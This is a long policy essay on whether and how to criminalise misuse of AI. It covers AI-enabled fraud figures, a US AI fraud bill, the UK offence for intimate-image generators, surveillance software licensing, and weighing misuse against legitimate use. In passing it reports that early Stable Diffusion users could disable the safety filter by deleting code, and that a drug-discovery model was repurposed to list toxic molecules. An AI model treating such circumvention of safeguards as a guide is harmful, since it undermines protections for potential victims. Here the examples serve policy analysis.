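Existing crimes do not cover every misuse of AI. In an essay for the website LawTech.Asia, Suki checked whether Singapore's criminal law already dealt with several misuses of generative AI. The offence of cheating by personation covered cloned voices, because it did not specify how the cheat had to pretend to be someone else. But distributing intimate images was an offence only if the distributor had reason to believe it would humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. A stranger who passed on a deepfake could say he thought the woman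 was a pornographic actor. The law also excluded images so altered that no reasonable person would believe they showed the victim, so people who made unconvincing deepfakes could escape liability. Suki therefore recommended reforming the law on sexual deepfakes but not on scams.

### How much fraud involves AI

King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, surveyed what was then a small literature, which they found mostly through searches in October 2017. Their evidence that AI could be used for crime came from two research experiments. In one, researchers used machine learning to tailor phishing messages to individual social media users. In the other, trading agents in a simulated market learned to profit by placing deceptive orders.

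By contrast, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in a single year, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre and 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and calls that imitate a loved one in distress, like the one to the father, for just over $5 million. In Britain, the City of London Police say that reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024-25 to 956 in 2025-26, and the losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

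These figures are probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much, because they depend on victims noticing the AI, and someone who spent weeks chatting to a model may never have suspected it. The FBI infers from the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the total would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. Some of the British increase may also come from people becoming quicker to suspect AI.

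Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because so many of them concern investment scams, which involve large losses even without AI. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss is about $145,000 for those that mention AI and $118,500 overall.

### Ten messages and 100,000

The most obvious possible gap in existing law is scale. Suppose Dina writes ten messages by hand, pretending to be each recipient's bank, and Erik has a model write and send 100,000 messages of the same kind. Dina's messages fool one person in ten, Erik's fool one in a thousand, and every victim loses £500. The numbers are illustrative, and the table applies English law to both cases.

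| | Dina: 10 by hand | Erik: 100,000 with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and total loss | 1 victim, £500 | 100 victims, £50,000 |
| Definition of the crime | Complete at the first message | Complete at the first message |
| Charge | A single count, or several | Sample counts, or one count for the whole campaign |
| Sentence | Reflects one small loss | Reflects the larger loss and the number of victims |

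The definition of fraud barely distinguishes between them. It focuses on the lie, and the prosecution does not have to prove any loss, so Erik's other 99,999 messages do not make him any guiltier of the offence he committed with the first. Scale matters mainly at sentencing, where English courts consider how much money the offender took or tried to take, and treat a large number of victims as a sign of greater blame.

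So scale leaves a gap only if the maximum sentence is too low for the worst cases. Ten years seems ample for Erik, but it might be too short for someone who ran a campaign a thousand times larger. It might also be too short for someone who ran an enormous pyramid scheme without AI. A legislature worried about this could raise the maximum for all very large frauds.

How prosecutors frame the charge matters more to the victims. The CPS warns that the court can compensate only victims named in the indictment or in the list of other offences the defendant admits. If prosecutors choose five sample messages to keep Erik's trial simple, and he admits nothing else, the other 95 victims may get nothing from the criminal court, and a heavier penalty for using AI would not help them.

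### Fraud without a script

A fraudster can now tell an AI agent to pose as a bank and get money from the people on a list, then leave it to decide what lies to tell and write every message. King and colleagues quote another scholar's worry that autonomous systems can "splinter" a crime, so that the human has the guilty mind and the machine carries out the act. That is not much of an obstacle to applying fraud law here, because the fraudster chose the deception and set the agent to work in order to profit from it. A court would have little reason to treat the agent's messages differently from a recording he played down the phone.

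A harder case is a trader who tells an AI agent to sell as many holiday flats as possible and says nothing about lying. Suppose the agent invents a sea view. The trader does not know this at first, so the knowledge element of the offence is missing. If buyers then complain, and the trader reads the complaints but leaves the agent running, the trader now knows that the agent's statements might be untrue. The CPS also says that failing to correct a false impression can sometimes complete the offence, so a prosecution looks possible, though the trader could still deny being dishonest.

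A trader who deliberately avoids reading the complaints is safer from a fraud conviction. The CPS requires actual knowledge that a statement might be untrue, and says that awareness of a risk is not enough. King and colleagues cite the concern that requiring knowledge rewards people for not finding out what their systems do. AI makes this weakness in existing law worse, although bosses who avoid asking how their sales staff hit their targets have long benefited from it too. Fraud law is even harder to apply when an AI agent commits a fraud that nobody asked for or could have foreseen, because there may be nobody with a guilty mind.

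### Finding the fraudster

Whether most fraudsters who use AI are punished depends more on whether the police find them than on how the law defines fraud, and the risk of being found is usually low. The UK government's *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* says that over two-thirds of scams originate abroad. AI makes investigation harder in at least one way. The FBI describes investment scammers who use it to generate thousands of conversations that each look different, so there may be no shared script to connect the victims. But a fraudster who uses a commercial chatbot may leave a record of asking for the lie, which would be excellent evidence of intent if the provider kept it.

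A new offence does not address any of these problems. If it requires proof that the defendant used AI, investigators who have not yet found the offender will have one more fact to establish.

### Heavier penalties for using AI

Some legislators want a new offence anyway, or at least a heavier penalty. In November 2025, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a new version of a 2024 bill. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and as of June 2026 Congress.wiki listed no further progress. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

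The bill would allow a fine of up to $1 million for mail or wire fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The usual maximum is $250,000, FedScoop reported when the earlier version appeared. According to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), an article on Lieu's website, the bill would also raise the maximum prison terms. But the maximums in the bill's text, 20 years for AI-assisted mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, already apply. Even the higher fine would often make no difference, because federal courts can fine offenders twice what they gained or their victims lost. Someone who took $600,000 can already be fined $1.2 million.

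The bill's drafting might even lower the maximum penalty for some frauds. Wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to 30 years in prison. The bill's provision on AI sets a maximum of 20 years and does not specify which limit applies when someone uses AI in a fraud that affects a bank, so a defence lawyer could argue for the lower one.

The bill would also add AI to the offence of impersonating a federal official, while protecting satire that clearly discloses that it is not authentic. The bill cites calls in 2025 in which someone used AI to imitate the voice of the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. Pretending to be an official to get something of value is already a crime, whatever the method, so the new wording seems mainly to confirm what the law covers.

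Lieu's office has published Dunn's argument that "our laws must keep up" with AI. One possible reason is deterrence. If AI makes fraud cheaper and more profitable, a penalty that used to deter people may no longer do so. But a penalty deters only people who think they might face it. Suppose courts convict one fraudster in a thousand. Raising the fine from $250,000 to $1 million raises the average fine a fraudster can expect from $250 to $1,000. Convicting four in a thousand would raise the expected fine by the same amount without changing the maximum, and would also quadruple the expected prison time.

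The other argument is about labelling. People should be able to tell from an offence's name what the offender did wrong, and "fraud" seems an incomplete description of making a father listen to what sounds like his daughter sobbing. The word also leaves out the daughter, whom the caller may have wronged by using her voice. I think this is the better argument for a new law, but it supports a different law from the bill before Congress.

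A penalty for any use of AI in a fraud would apply equally to a scammer who only used a model to correct spelling. An offence of impersonating a real person to frighten or cheat someone would describe the wrong more accurately, and would also cover impersonators who don't use AI.

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak gives the fullest case against adding offences that overlap with existing ones. Gardner's review of Husak's book *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets out the main points. When there are too many crimes, people cannot reasonably be expected to know what the law says. Extra charges give prosecutors leverage, because they can offer to drop one if the defendant pleads guilty to another and gives up the right to a full trial. The more conduct the law covers, the more officials' choices determine who is prosecuted.

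The first objection has little force here, since people already know that cheating someone with a cloned voice is illegal. The second is more serious, because a prosecutor could threaten to allege AI use against any fraud defendant who had a chatbot polish an email, then offer to drop the allegation in return for a guilty plea. As more people write with AI, prosecutors could make that threat in almost every fraud case, and the AI label would no longer identify an unusually bad kind of fraud. If the case did go to trial, a US jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had used AI before the court could rely on the higher maximum sentence.

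Husak argues in *Applying Ultima Ratio* (2005) that if criminal law exists partly to express condemnation, civil remedies will hardly ever express it as well, so the last-resort principle will hardly ever rule out criminalising conduct that deserves condemnation. But that argument compares criminal law with its alternatives. Criminal law already condemns fraud, so the question here is what a second provision for AI fraud would add. In *Overcriminalization*, Husak proposes that a criminal law should directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. A provision that prevents no fraud beyond what the existing offence prevents would be unlikely to meet either condition.

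Its supporters could reply that it sends a message about AI, and Husak seems willing to let the state count that as an interest. But on Gardner's version of the harm principle, the message must also prevent enough harm to justify the law. That would be difficult to show, because many scammers are abroad and there is little sign that they know what American statutes say.

Congress has other options that do not depend on proving AI use. In September 2026 the House passed a bill to give state and local police more resources to investigate scams against older people, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bill to Give Local Police More Tools* (2026). Talcott's *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress the following month for mandatory minimum sentences for fraud against federal benefits programmes. The sentencing proposal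 would affect only fraudsters who are caught, while the policing bill at least aims to catch more of them.

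## Deciding whether to ban a tool: surveillance software, image generators and general-purpose models

Supplying a tool harms nobody until someone else chooses to misuse it, so a lawmaker who wants to ban the tool has to explain why the supplier should answer for another person's choice. A ban can still look like the most efficient way to prevent the harm, because one supplier may serve thousands of users, and police can often find the company that sold a tool when they cannot find the person who misused it.

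In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) describe a market in which specialists sell hacking tools and phishing schemes to criminals who lack the skill to make their own. Generative AI lets people with little technical knowledge do some of this work without the specialists, which makes it more pressing to decide whether to ban a tool. Fiorinelli and Zucca want the EU to act against the misuse of such tools as well as prosecute cybercrime and require better security.

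### When a supplier answers for someone else's choice

The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch asks when the state may fairly blame someone for a remote harm of this kind. Duff and Marshall illustrate the problem with a man who leaves a gun and ammunition in his car. A thief breaks in, takes the gun and shoots someone. The owner made the shooting possible, but the thief chose to do it. On von Hirsch's account, the state may hold the owner responsible only if it can fairly impute the shooting to him, which takes more than showing that he helped to cause it. He must have had some "normative involvement" in what the thief did, for instance by leaving the gun there to help him. (Harm can also be remote because it takes many people's small contributions to produce it, which raises different problems.)

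Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013) reviews the book in which von Hirsch and Andrew Simester develop this view. For them, the harm principle can apply even when another person's choice comes between the conduct and the harm. That choice matters because it makes the first person's wrongdoing harder to show. They also require the eventual harm to be something the state could punish if it followed directly from the conduct. So a legislature could not ban essay-writing software on the ground that it makes students lazy, because laziness is not a crime.

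Ferzan objects that Simester and von Hirsch never fully explain what makes conduct wrong. Many ordinary acts could lead to harm through someone else's choice. If wrongness is the main limit on punishing them, legislators need to know what makes an act wrong. Ferzan thinks that without an answer, the harm principle "has stretched itself to the breaking point".

Baker gives a stricter and more definite test in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. People are normatively involved in someone else's crime if they knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it or underwrite it. Baker's main target is the "broken windows" argument for punishing beggars, which holds that begging signals to criminals that nobody polices the area. A beggar who sits quietly on a pavement does none of the things in Baker's test, so punishing the beggar to deter burglars would be unfair. Baker would override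 this limit only when necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm.

Suppose Farah sells a nudification app with the slogan "See your classmates undressed". She encourages the abuse, so she clearly fails Baker's test. George sells an ordinary photo editor. He knows that a few of his million customers will use it to make sexual fakes, but not which ones. Whether he knowingly assists them depends on how specific his knowledge must be. If it is enough to know that somebody will misuse the product, then makers of knives, cameras and phones knowingly assist misuse too. If a supplier must know about a particular customer, Farah could drop the slogan, delete her records and claim to know nothing.

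The proportion of harmful uses seems to distinguish Farah from George better than the word "knowingly" does. Husak similarly proposes that if an offence covers some harmless people, more than half of those who commit it must cause harm or create an unjustified risk of it. Suppose a country has 20 suppliers like Farah and 200 like George. An offence of supplying any software that can make a realistic nude would cover all 220, of whom only about 9% create an unjustified risk. An offence limited to software designed for making nudes of real people without their consent would cover only the 20 suppliers like Farah.

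Duff and Marshall are less sure that a majority is always necessary. They think a lawmaker might accept a rule that mostly catches harmless people if the possible harm is serious enough and the restriction light enough. Meeting Husak's condition also doesn't justify convicting the harmless minority. Even if 90% of the suppliers an offence covers are like Farah, the state still needs a reason to convict the other 10%.

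### Surveillance software and the missing licence

A program could hide on someone's phone, record their calls and use a speech model to alert the buyer whenever the phone's owner mentions a lawyer or a women's refuge. The buyer commits the worst wrong, but the seller can easily foresee it.

US federal law has covered comparable devices since 1968. Section 2512 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to intentionally make, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors must also show a link to the mail or to interstate or foreign commerce, but they do not have to show that anyone intercepted any communications. The section also covers some advertising and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It exempts communications companies, government agencies and government contractors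 when they act in the normal course of their work.

The words "primarily useful" are meant to protect dual-use tools. A microphone hidden in a fountain pen is useful mainly for listening to people in secret. An ordinary phone hidden under a cushion can do the same, but its design doesn't make it primarily useful for that. The test therefore probably comes close to satisfying Husak's condition, and someone who sells the pen has a fair idea of what the buyer wants.

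The test works less well for software. American courts have disagreed about whether a program is a "device". Interception also means acquiring the contents of a communication, so the section does not cover a face-recognition service that tells a stalker the name and employer of a woman he photographed on a train. Sellers can also change a program's design easily. The maker of the hidden phone program could add a visible icon, call the product a parental monitor and let the buyer switch the icon off. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the design with the icon or without it.

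A legislature could instead require a licence to supply surveillance software. A regulator could check who buys the software, whether the people being monitored know about it, and how the supplier handles complaints. It could also approve useful work for which section 2512 has no general exemption, such as a private firm testing a client's security with the client's consent.

Duff and Marshall explain why lawmakers turn to detailed rules like these. People arguably have a civic responsibility not to make it too easy for others to do harm. But if the law required only "reasonable care", gun owners would have little idea what they were allowed to do, and would disagree about it. Rules on who may own a gun and how to store it make this clear.

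Licensing rules also criminalise people who are safe without a licence. In Duff and Marshall's example, someone keeps a gun without a licence but is as safe as any licensed owner, and knows it. Similarly, Hana sells interception software to three banks that test their own phones. She has checked each bank carefully but has never applied for a licence. Her conduct falls outside the Harmful Conduct Principle, as does that of Carla, the expert driver who was over the alcohol limit.

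Any reason for making Hana's conduct a crime has to come from the licensing scheme. A regulator can spot dangerous sellers more easily if every safe seller is on the register. Duff and Marshall make a similar point about requiring drivers to produce a licence when the police ask. Failing to produce one puts nobody at risk, but the requirement makes the other rules easier to enforce. Their argument for alcohol limits implies that Hana does wrong if she fails to register, provided the scheme is well designed and doesn't burden her unreasonably.

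That argument supports only a modest offence. Duff and Marshall suggest that a rule-breaking offence should require knowledge, recklessness or negligence about the facts that amount to a breach. If Hana reasonably believed that her lawyer had obtained the licence, she should not be guilty. They also think judges should not assume an unproved danger when sentencing someone for breaking a rule. A judge should therefore sentence Hana for trading without a licence, not for the stalking that other people's unlicensed software makes possible. A civil fine might be enough for a first breach, with the criminal offence reserved for sellers who carry on after the regulator has refused them a licence or warned them.

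Surveillance is also an awkward case for licensing because the state that issues the licences may be the biggest customer. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) lists the Chinese government's surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as an example of AI misuse. A seller could hold a licence for every part of that system. The duty to obey that Duff and Marshall describe depends on the rules serving the common good, so citizens would have much less reason to comply with a licensing scheme that mainly protects the government's suppliers.

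### Software that makes fake intimate images

England and Wales now have an offence aimed squarely at people like Farah. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added it to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and it came into force on 29 June 2026. (The EU's ban on the same kind of software is regulatory.) The prosecution has to prove that:

- the defendant made or adapted a thing, or supplied or offered to supply one; and
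- a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant did so for use in creating purported intimate images of a person, or in helping to create them.

"Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so Farah cannot avoid the offence by running her app on a remote server instead of selling copies. "Purported intimate images" are the same realistic fakes that the offence of creating an image covers.

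The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a fine or both. A user who creates one of these images without consent faces at most six months. The difference is defensible because one supplier may enable thousands of users, though the Act does not require proof that anyone used the tool. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also give the police their details under the notification rules for sex offenders.

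If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it or connived in it are also guilty. British nationals and companies can commit it abroad, so a British developer can't avoid liability by moving to Portugal. Foreign developers are much harder for British police to reach.

A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. There are separate defences for people who investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it. Internet companies do not commit the offence by merely carrying data. A company that stores a user's files online also does not commit it if the company did not know they contained a generator and removes them promptly once it knows.

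The most controversial feature is probably the missing fault element. In the Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the government calls this a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove what the defendant knew or intended. It argues that the offence is still fair because prosecutors must prove the supply and the tool's apparent purpose beyond reasonable doubt. Suppliers must prove the reasonable-steps defence themselves, but they know what steps they took. The government thinks the offence would be much harder to prosecute if prosecutors had to disprove the defence.

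"Strict liability" is a slight overstatement. Someone who supplies a tool without noticing its obvious purpose has at least been careless, so the reasonable-person test works rather like a negligence requirement. But carelessness is much less culpable than knowing assistance or intentional encouragement, and Baker's test would not normally allow a three-year sentence for it. According to Ferzan, Simester and von Hirsch also oppose criminal censure without culpability. Even the English offence of supplying articles for fraud requires the supplier to know or intend something about their use.

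Requiring proof of knowledge would have hindered prosecutors little in a case like Farah's, because her own slogan proves what she knew. It would have hindered them more against a supplier who deliberately avoids looking at what customers upload. Parliament could have closed that gap more narrowly by accepting recklessness, which would have required proof that the supplier was aware of the risk and took it anyway.

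The offence also covers tools for making consensual images. Two ministers state in Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, that it will capture every intimate image generator, whatever kind of images people make with it. Suppose Isaac runs a service on which adult performers generate intimate pictures of themselves. He checks each customer's identity and blocks any face other than the customer's. A reasonable person would still think he supplies an intimate image generator, so he has to rely on the defence.

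The law treats Isaac better than Carla in one respect, because he can avoid conviction by proving that he was careful, while she commits an offence however safely she drives. But he has to show that he took *all* reasonable steps, and he cannot be certain before a trial which steps a court will expect. A cautious person in his position might close the service. How serious a loss that is depends on how much one values the service, but Ashworth would want lawmakers to take this sort of side effect into account.

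George should be safe, since nobody would think he supplies a photo editor so that people can make intimate images. His position is less clear if he adds an AI feature, learns that thousands of customers use it to undress people, and leaves it as it is. His knowledge is arguably one of "the circumstances" that a reasonable person would consider. The wording seems to allow a court to decide either that he now supplies the feature for that use or that he still supplies an ordinary editor that people abuse. The Home Office guidance for police is non-statutory, so it cannot settle the question for a court.

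Members of the House of Lords raised the same problem about a parallel offence for generators of child sexual abuse images. Under the section of the Act headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which was not yet in force in July 2026, it will be a crime even to possess one. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Punishing possession is easier to justify here than for most tools, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to have such a generator apart from testing and law enforcement.

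In March 2026 Baroness Kidron complained that the government had made this offence so narrow that it did not cover most service providers (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). She cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that people had used Grok's nudification tool to make at least 23,000 images featuring children. She said Ofcom had announced that it could not take enforcement action against Grok and would instead act against X for distributing the images. If she was right, an offence limited to purpose-built generators would not have covered one of the most widely used tools.

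Kidron proposed regulating general-purpose models rather than banning them. Her amendment would make providers of online services, including large language models, assess the risk that people could use these services to create such images. A provider that found a risk would have two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on measures to reduce it. Providers outside the existing online safety regime would commit an offence if they failed to agree on those measures or carry them out. The penalty would be up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Ministers had earlier called the burden of such proposals "unmanageable and unnecessary".

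This is close to Duff and Marshall's route to a criminal law, which starts with a rule that helps to prevent harm and then makes it an offence to break that rule. Under Kidron's proposal, the provider would be at fault for failing to deal with a known risk, which is easier to defend than blaming it for each image that a stranger made.

### Weighing misuse against use

A general-purpose model may write software, translate letters and help a doctor to read the research literature. It may also help a few people to do grave harm. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way of comparing such a model with a tool like Farah's. They start from the observation that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To assess a restriction, they multiply two ratios:

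- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the legitimate uses)

Their equation for the Targetedness Ratio divides the reduction in misuse by the loss of legitimate use, but one sentence in their paper inverts this. The equation must be right, because they go on to treat a high ratio as desirable.

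The Value Ratio is the total harm a tool does divided by the total good it does. The Targetedness Ratio is the fraction of that harm a restriction removes divided by the fraction of the good it removes. Multiplying the two gives the amount of harm removed divided by the amount of good removed, which counts in favour of the restriction if it is above 1 and against it if it is below 1.

Suppose people misuse Farah's app 900 times a year and use it legitimately 100 times. Each misuse does 10 units of harm, and each legitimate use is worth 1 unit. People misuse a general-purpose model 100 times a year and use it legitimately a million times. Each of those misuses does 100 units of harm, and each legitimate use is again worth 1 unit. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that stopping a use removes all of its harm or value.

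| Restriction | Value Ratio | Targetedness Ratio | Harm prevented ÷ benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Farah's app | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Ban the general-purpose model | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Crude filter on the model: stops 80% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses | 0.01 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Precise filter on the model: stops 80% of misuses and 0.1% of legitimate uses | 0.01 | 800 | 8 |

The model does slightly more harm in total than the app, 10,000 units against 9,000. But banning the app would prevent 90 times more harm than the benefit lost, while banning the model would lose 100 times more benefit than the harm prevented. Even large errors in the numbers would not reverse the result for the app. If half of Farah's abusive customers moved to a rival app and all her legitimate customers gave up, the harm prevented would still be 45 times the benefit lost.

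Anderljung and Hazell reach the same conclusion about DeepNude, a real app that removed people's clothes in photographs. They think a restriction that makes such a tool worthless is a good thing. But they generally prefer measures that come later, such as removing harmful content or punishing the person who made it, because by then people know more about what the user was doing. A developer often cannot tell a scam email from a marketing email, or a criminal's question about breaking into a network from a security engineer's. They would restrict what a model can do, or who can use it, mainly where later measures are not enough, the harm is great and a well-targeted restriction is available.

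For the general-purpose model, the decision depends on how many legitimate requests the filter blocks. The two filters in the table stop the same number of misuses, but the crude one blocks 50,000 legitimate requests and the precise one 1,000. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell expected that filters on requests to image models would mostly block legitimate users. Even the precise filter in the table blocks more than 12 legitimate requests for every misuse it stops, because misuse is so rare.

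That error rate is tolerable because a wrongly blocked user loses very little and can rephrase the request or do the work another way. A criminal law that convicted 12 innocent people for every guilty one would be intolerable, even if its total benefits outweighed its harms. The trade-off can help a lawmaker decide whether a restriction is worthwhile, but a high score is not a reason to enforce it through the criminal courts.

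The arithmetic also allows many small benefits to outweigh a terrible wrong. If enough people enjoyed using Farah's app for harmless jokes, its Value Ratio would drop below 1, however badly it hurt the women in the other pictures. Someone who thinks those women have rights will not accept that their claims disappear when enough other people enjoy the app. The trade-off is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a victim has to put up with abuse.

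### A small, poorly known chance of catastrophe

Some possible misuses are so grave that one successful attempt would outweigh years of ordinary benefit. Anderljung and Hazell describe an experiment in which two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. The example shows how a valuable tool might contribute to a disaster, although someone would still have to make the substance and use it. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemical suppliers probably matter even more than controls on the model.

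Under Feinberg's rule, the graver a harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify legal intervention. To apply the rule to a general-purpose model, a lawmaker needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is. For the model to contribute to a catastrophe, four things might have to happen in the same year: someone tries to cause one, the model gives them help they could not have found elsewhere, they obtain the materials, and nobody stops them. If the best available estimate of each step's chance, given the steps before it, is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the chance of all four is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million.

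Suppose also that the catastrophe would do 100 billion units of harm, on the scale used for the table. The expected harm is then 10 million units a year at the high end of the range, which is ten times the model's annual benefit, so a ban looks clearly right. At the low end it is 1,000 units a year, a thousandth of the benefit, and a ban looks absurd. Feinberg's rule gives no way to choose between the two ends.

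Evidence about what models can do is of limited help to lawmakers. For image abuse, they have figures for harm that has already happened. Kidron, citing research mentioned by UNICEF, told the Lords that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had reported in a year that someone had manipulated their images into sexual ones. There is no comparable record for an AI-assisted catastrophe. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release and invite outsiders to test them too, but they warn that nobody can foresee every use. A worrying test result also bears mainly on one of the four steps, the help that the model gives. Lawmakers can learn little from it about how many people would try, or whether the police would catch them.

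Feinberg would tolerate the risks of extremely valuable conduct up to a "clear and present danger", and a general-purpose model may well be that valuable. But if the law has to wait until somebody is about to use the model for an attack, it may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. The rule about grave harms therefore seems to call for early action that the allowance for valuable conduct seems to forbid.

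A lawmaker can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the conduct more narrowly. The million legitimate uses are a reason to let a company offer the model, but not to let it omit a safeguard that would block few of them. Suppose the precise filter would lose 1,000 units a year in legitimate uses but cut the chance of catastrophe by 80%. It would be worth having if the chance without it were above 1 in 80 million. Almost the whole range is above that threshold, so the lawmaker can require the filter without knowing whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50 million.

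This won't work if the safeguard would destroy what makes the conduct valuable. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, but users can also remove its protections. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For such a model, a lawmaker has to compare the full value of open release with a probability of harm that nobody knows well, and Feinberg's rule is again little help.

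Even where a safeguard is clearly worth requiring, making it a crime to omit it needs further justification. A developer who omits it does not knowingly assist a terrorist they have never heard of. Baker's exception for extraordinarily grave harm might allow the state to criminally punish the developer anyway, but only if punishment is necessary. It would not be necessary if a regulator's fines or the threat of withdrawing permission to operate were enough to make developers comply.

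If the offence is necessary, it has to apply before anything goes wrong, since punishing a developer after a catastrophe does not help those who died. Most developers convicted under it will then be people whose models would never have hurt anyone. Like Hana, they could properly be convicted only of breaking a reasonable safety rule. A legislature would need to write that rule first, or at least in the same statute, and make it clear enough for developers to know how to comply.

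## Choosing between criminal, civil and regulatory law

A legislature that writes a safety rule for AI developers must also decide what should happen to a developer who breaks it. A regulator could impose a fine, victims could sue, or prosecutors could bring a criminal case. Lawmakers face the same choice about people who make sexual deepfakes and companies that supply the tools. Ashworth's minimum-criminalisation principle does not settle the choice, but lawmakers can use it to work out what they need to know before choosing.

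### Ashworth's checks as a procedure

A lawmaker can turn Ashworth's checks into four questions about a proposed offence:

1. Probable impact: who will change what they do, and whom will the police arrest?
2. Efficacy: how much of the harm will the offence prevent?
3. Side-effects: what damage will it do to offenders, their families and people who have done nothing wrong?
4. Other forms of control: how much of the harm would a milder measure prevent, and what damage would that measure do?

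The fourth question is worth answering early because it can change the answer to the second. Suppose an offence of making sexual deepfakes would prevent 500 of them a year, and a rule requiring safeguards in image generators would prevent 450 of the same 500. If the rule is already in place, the offence prevents only 50 more, and lawmakers have to weigh the arrests, trials and criminal records against the benefit of preventing those 50 deepfakes.

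Jareborg suggests an order in which to consider milder measures, though he has never seen a full discussion of what the order should be. The state should start from a presumption against interfering. If it must interfere, it should prefer help, insurance and licensing to coercion. For deepfakes, help could mean a public service that helps victims get images taken down. Coercion need not involve a penalty, since a court can order a website to remove an image without punishing anyone. If penalties are necessary, damages may be preferable to a regulator's fine, and criminal punishment comes last.

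Jareborg also lists six kinds of argument about whether to create an offence:

- Blameworthiness: the conduct deserves the censure that punishment expresses. How much it deserves depends on the harm or danger and on the offender's state of mind.
- Need: nothing milder would protect people well enough.
- Moderation: punishment would be excessive, even though the conduct is blameworthy to some extent. This can only count against an offence.
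- Inefficiency: the offence would not work, perhaps because the police would rarely catch anyone or because prosecutors would struggle to prove part of it. This too can only count against an offence.
- Control costs: a milder measure may take far more money and staff, which favours an offence. But the police and courts may be unable to cope with the extra cases.
- The victim's interests: the state investigates and brings the case, so the victim does not have to. Some victims, however, would rather keep the matter private.

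Jareborg thinks the argument from need works best as an objection. Lawmakers rarely know how much a new offence will achieve, or say how much of the problem they could tolerate. But they can sometimes see that an offence is unnecessary, for instance when the potential offenders are so few and so easy to identify that officials can supervise each of them. That description fits the companies that train the largest AI models well, but not the people who use the models.

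### What a new offence costs

Jareborg says governments often turn to criminal law first, partly because a new offence has no obvious immediate cost in the budget. Edwards gives a fuller account that includes the harm punishment does to offenders. Some of this harm is intentional, such as the loss of liberty in prison. Some is a side effect. An offender may suffer abuse from other prisoners, develop an addiction or never get back to a career. A fixed fine that a rich offender barely notices can leave a poor one in serious trouble.

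Lawmakers can easily miss the harm a new offence does to people who are investigated but not convicted. If the police investigate 1,000 people a year under a new deepfake offence and the courts convict 200, a lawmaker who considers only the harm done by sentences will overlook the harm to the other 800.

An offence can also do harm before the police suspect anyone. Edwards discusses both cautious people who give up lawful projects and people who feel that the state has condemned their whole way of life. His example of the second is a religious group that forcibly circumcises ten-year-olds. A ban may be right, but members who see the practice as essential to their religion may take the ban as an attack on everything else they value. The effect would probably be weaker for most misuses of AI, though people who make erotic art with image generators might react similarly to a badly explained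 offence.

Edwards's worry applies to any tool whose users cannot control whom it hurts, not only to criminal law. For example, a regulatory fine that closes a software company also hurts employees who had no say in its safeguards. A lawmaker should therefore list the side-effects of each alternative to criminal law too.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the three routes in general terms. Details vary between countries.

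| | Lawsuit | Regulatory order or fine | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The victim | A public body | Usually police and prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | Usually more likely than not | Varies, but often lower than in a criminal case | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who pays for the case | The victim at first, though the loser may have to repay some of it | The public or the regulated industry | The public |
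| Speed | Often slow, though courts can make urgent orders | Orders can be quick, large fines slow | Arrests can be quick, trials slow |
| Censure | Little | Some, if the regulator publishes its findings | Strong |
| Anonymous wrongdoers | Poor, because the victim has to identify them | Poor against users, but can target the platform or tool | Better, because police can search and seize |
| Foreign wrongdoers | Poor, unless they have assets within reach | Better if they want access to the market | Poor without help from the other country |
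| Penniless wrongdoers | Poor, because they cannot pay damages | Poor for fines, though an order may still help | Better, because prison does not depend on money |

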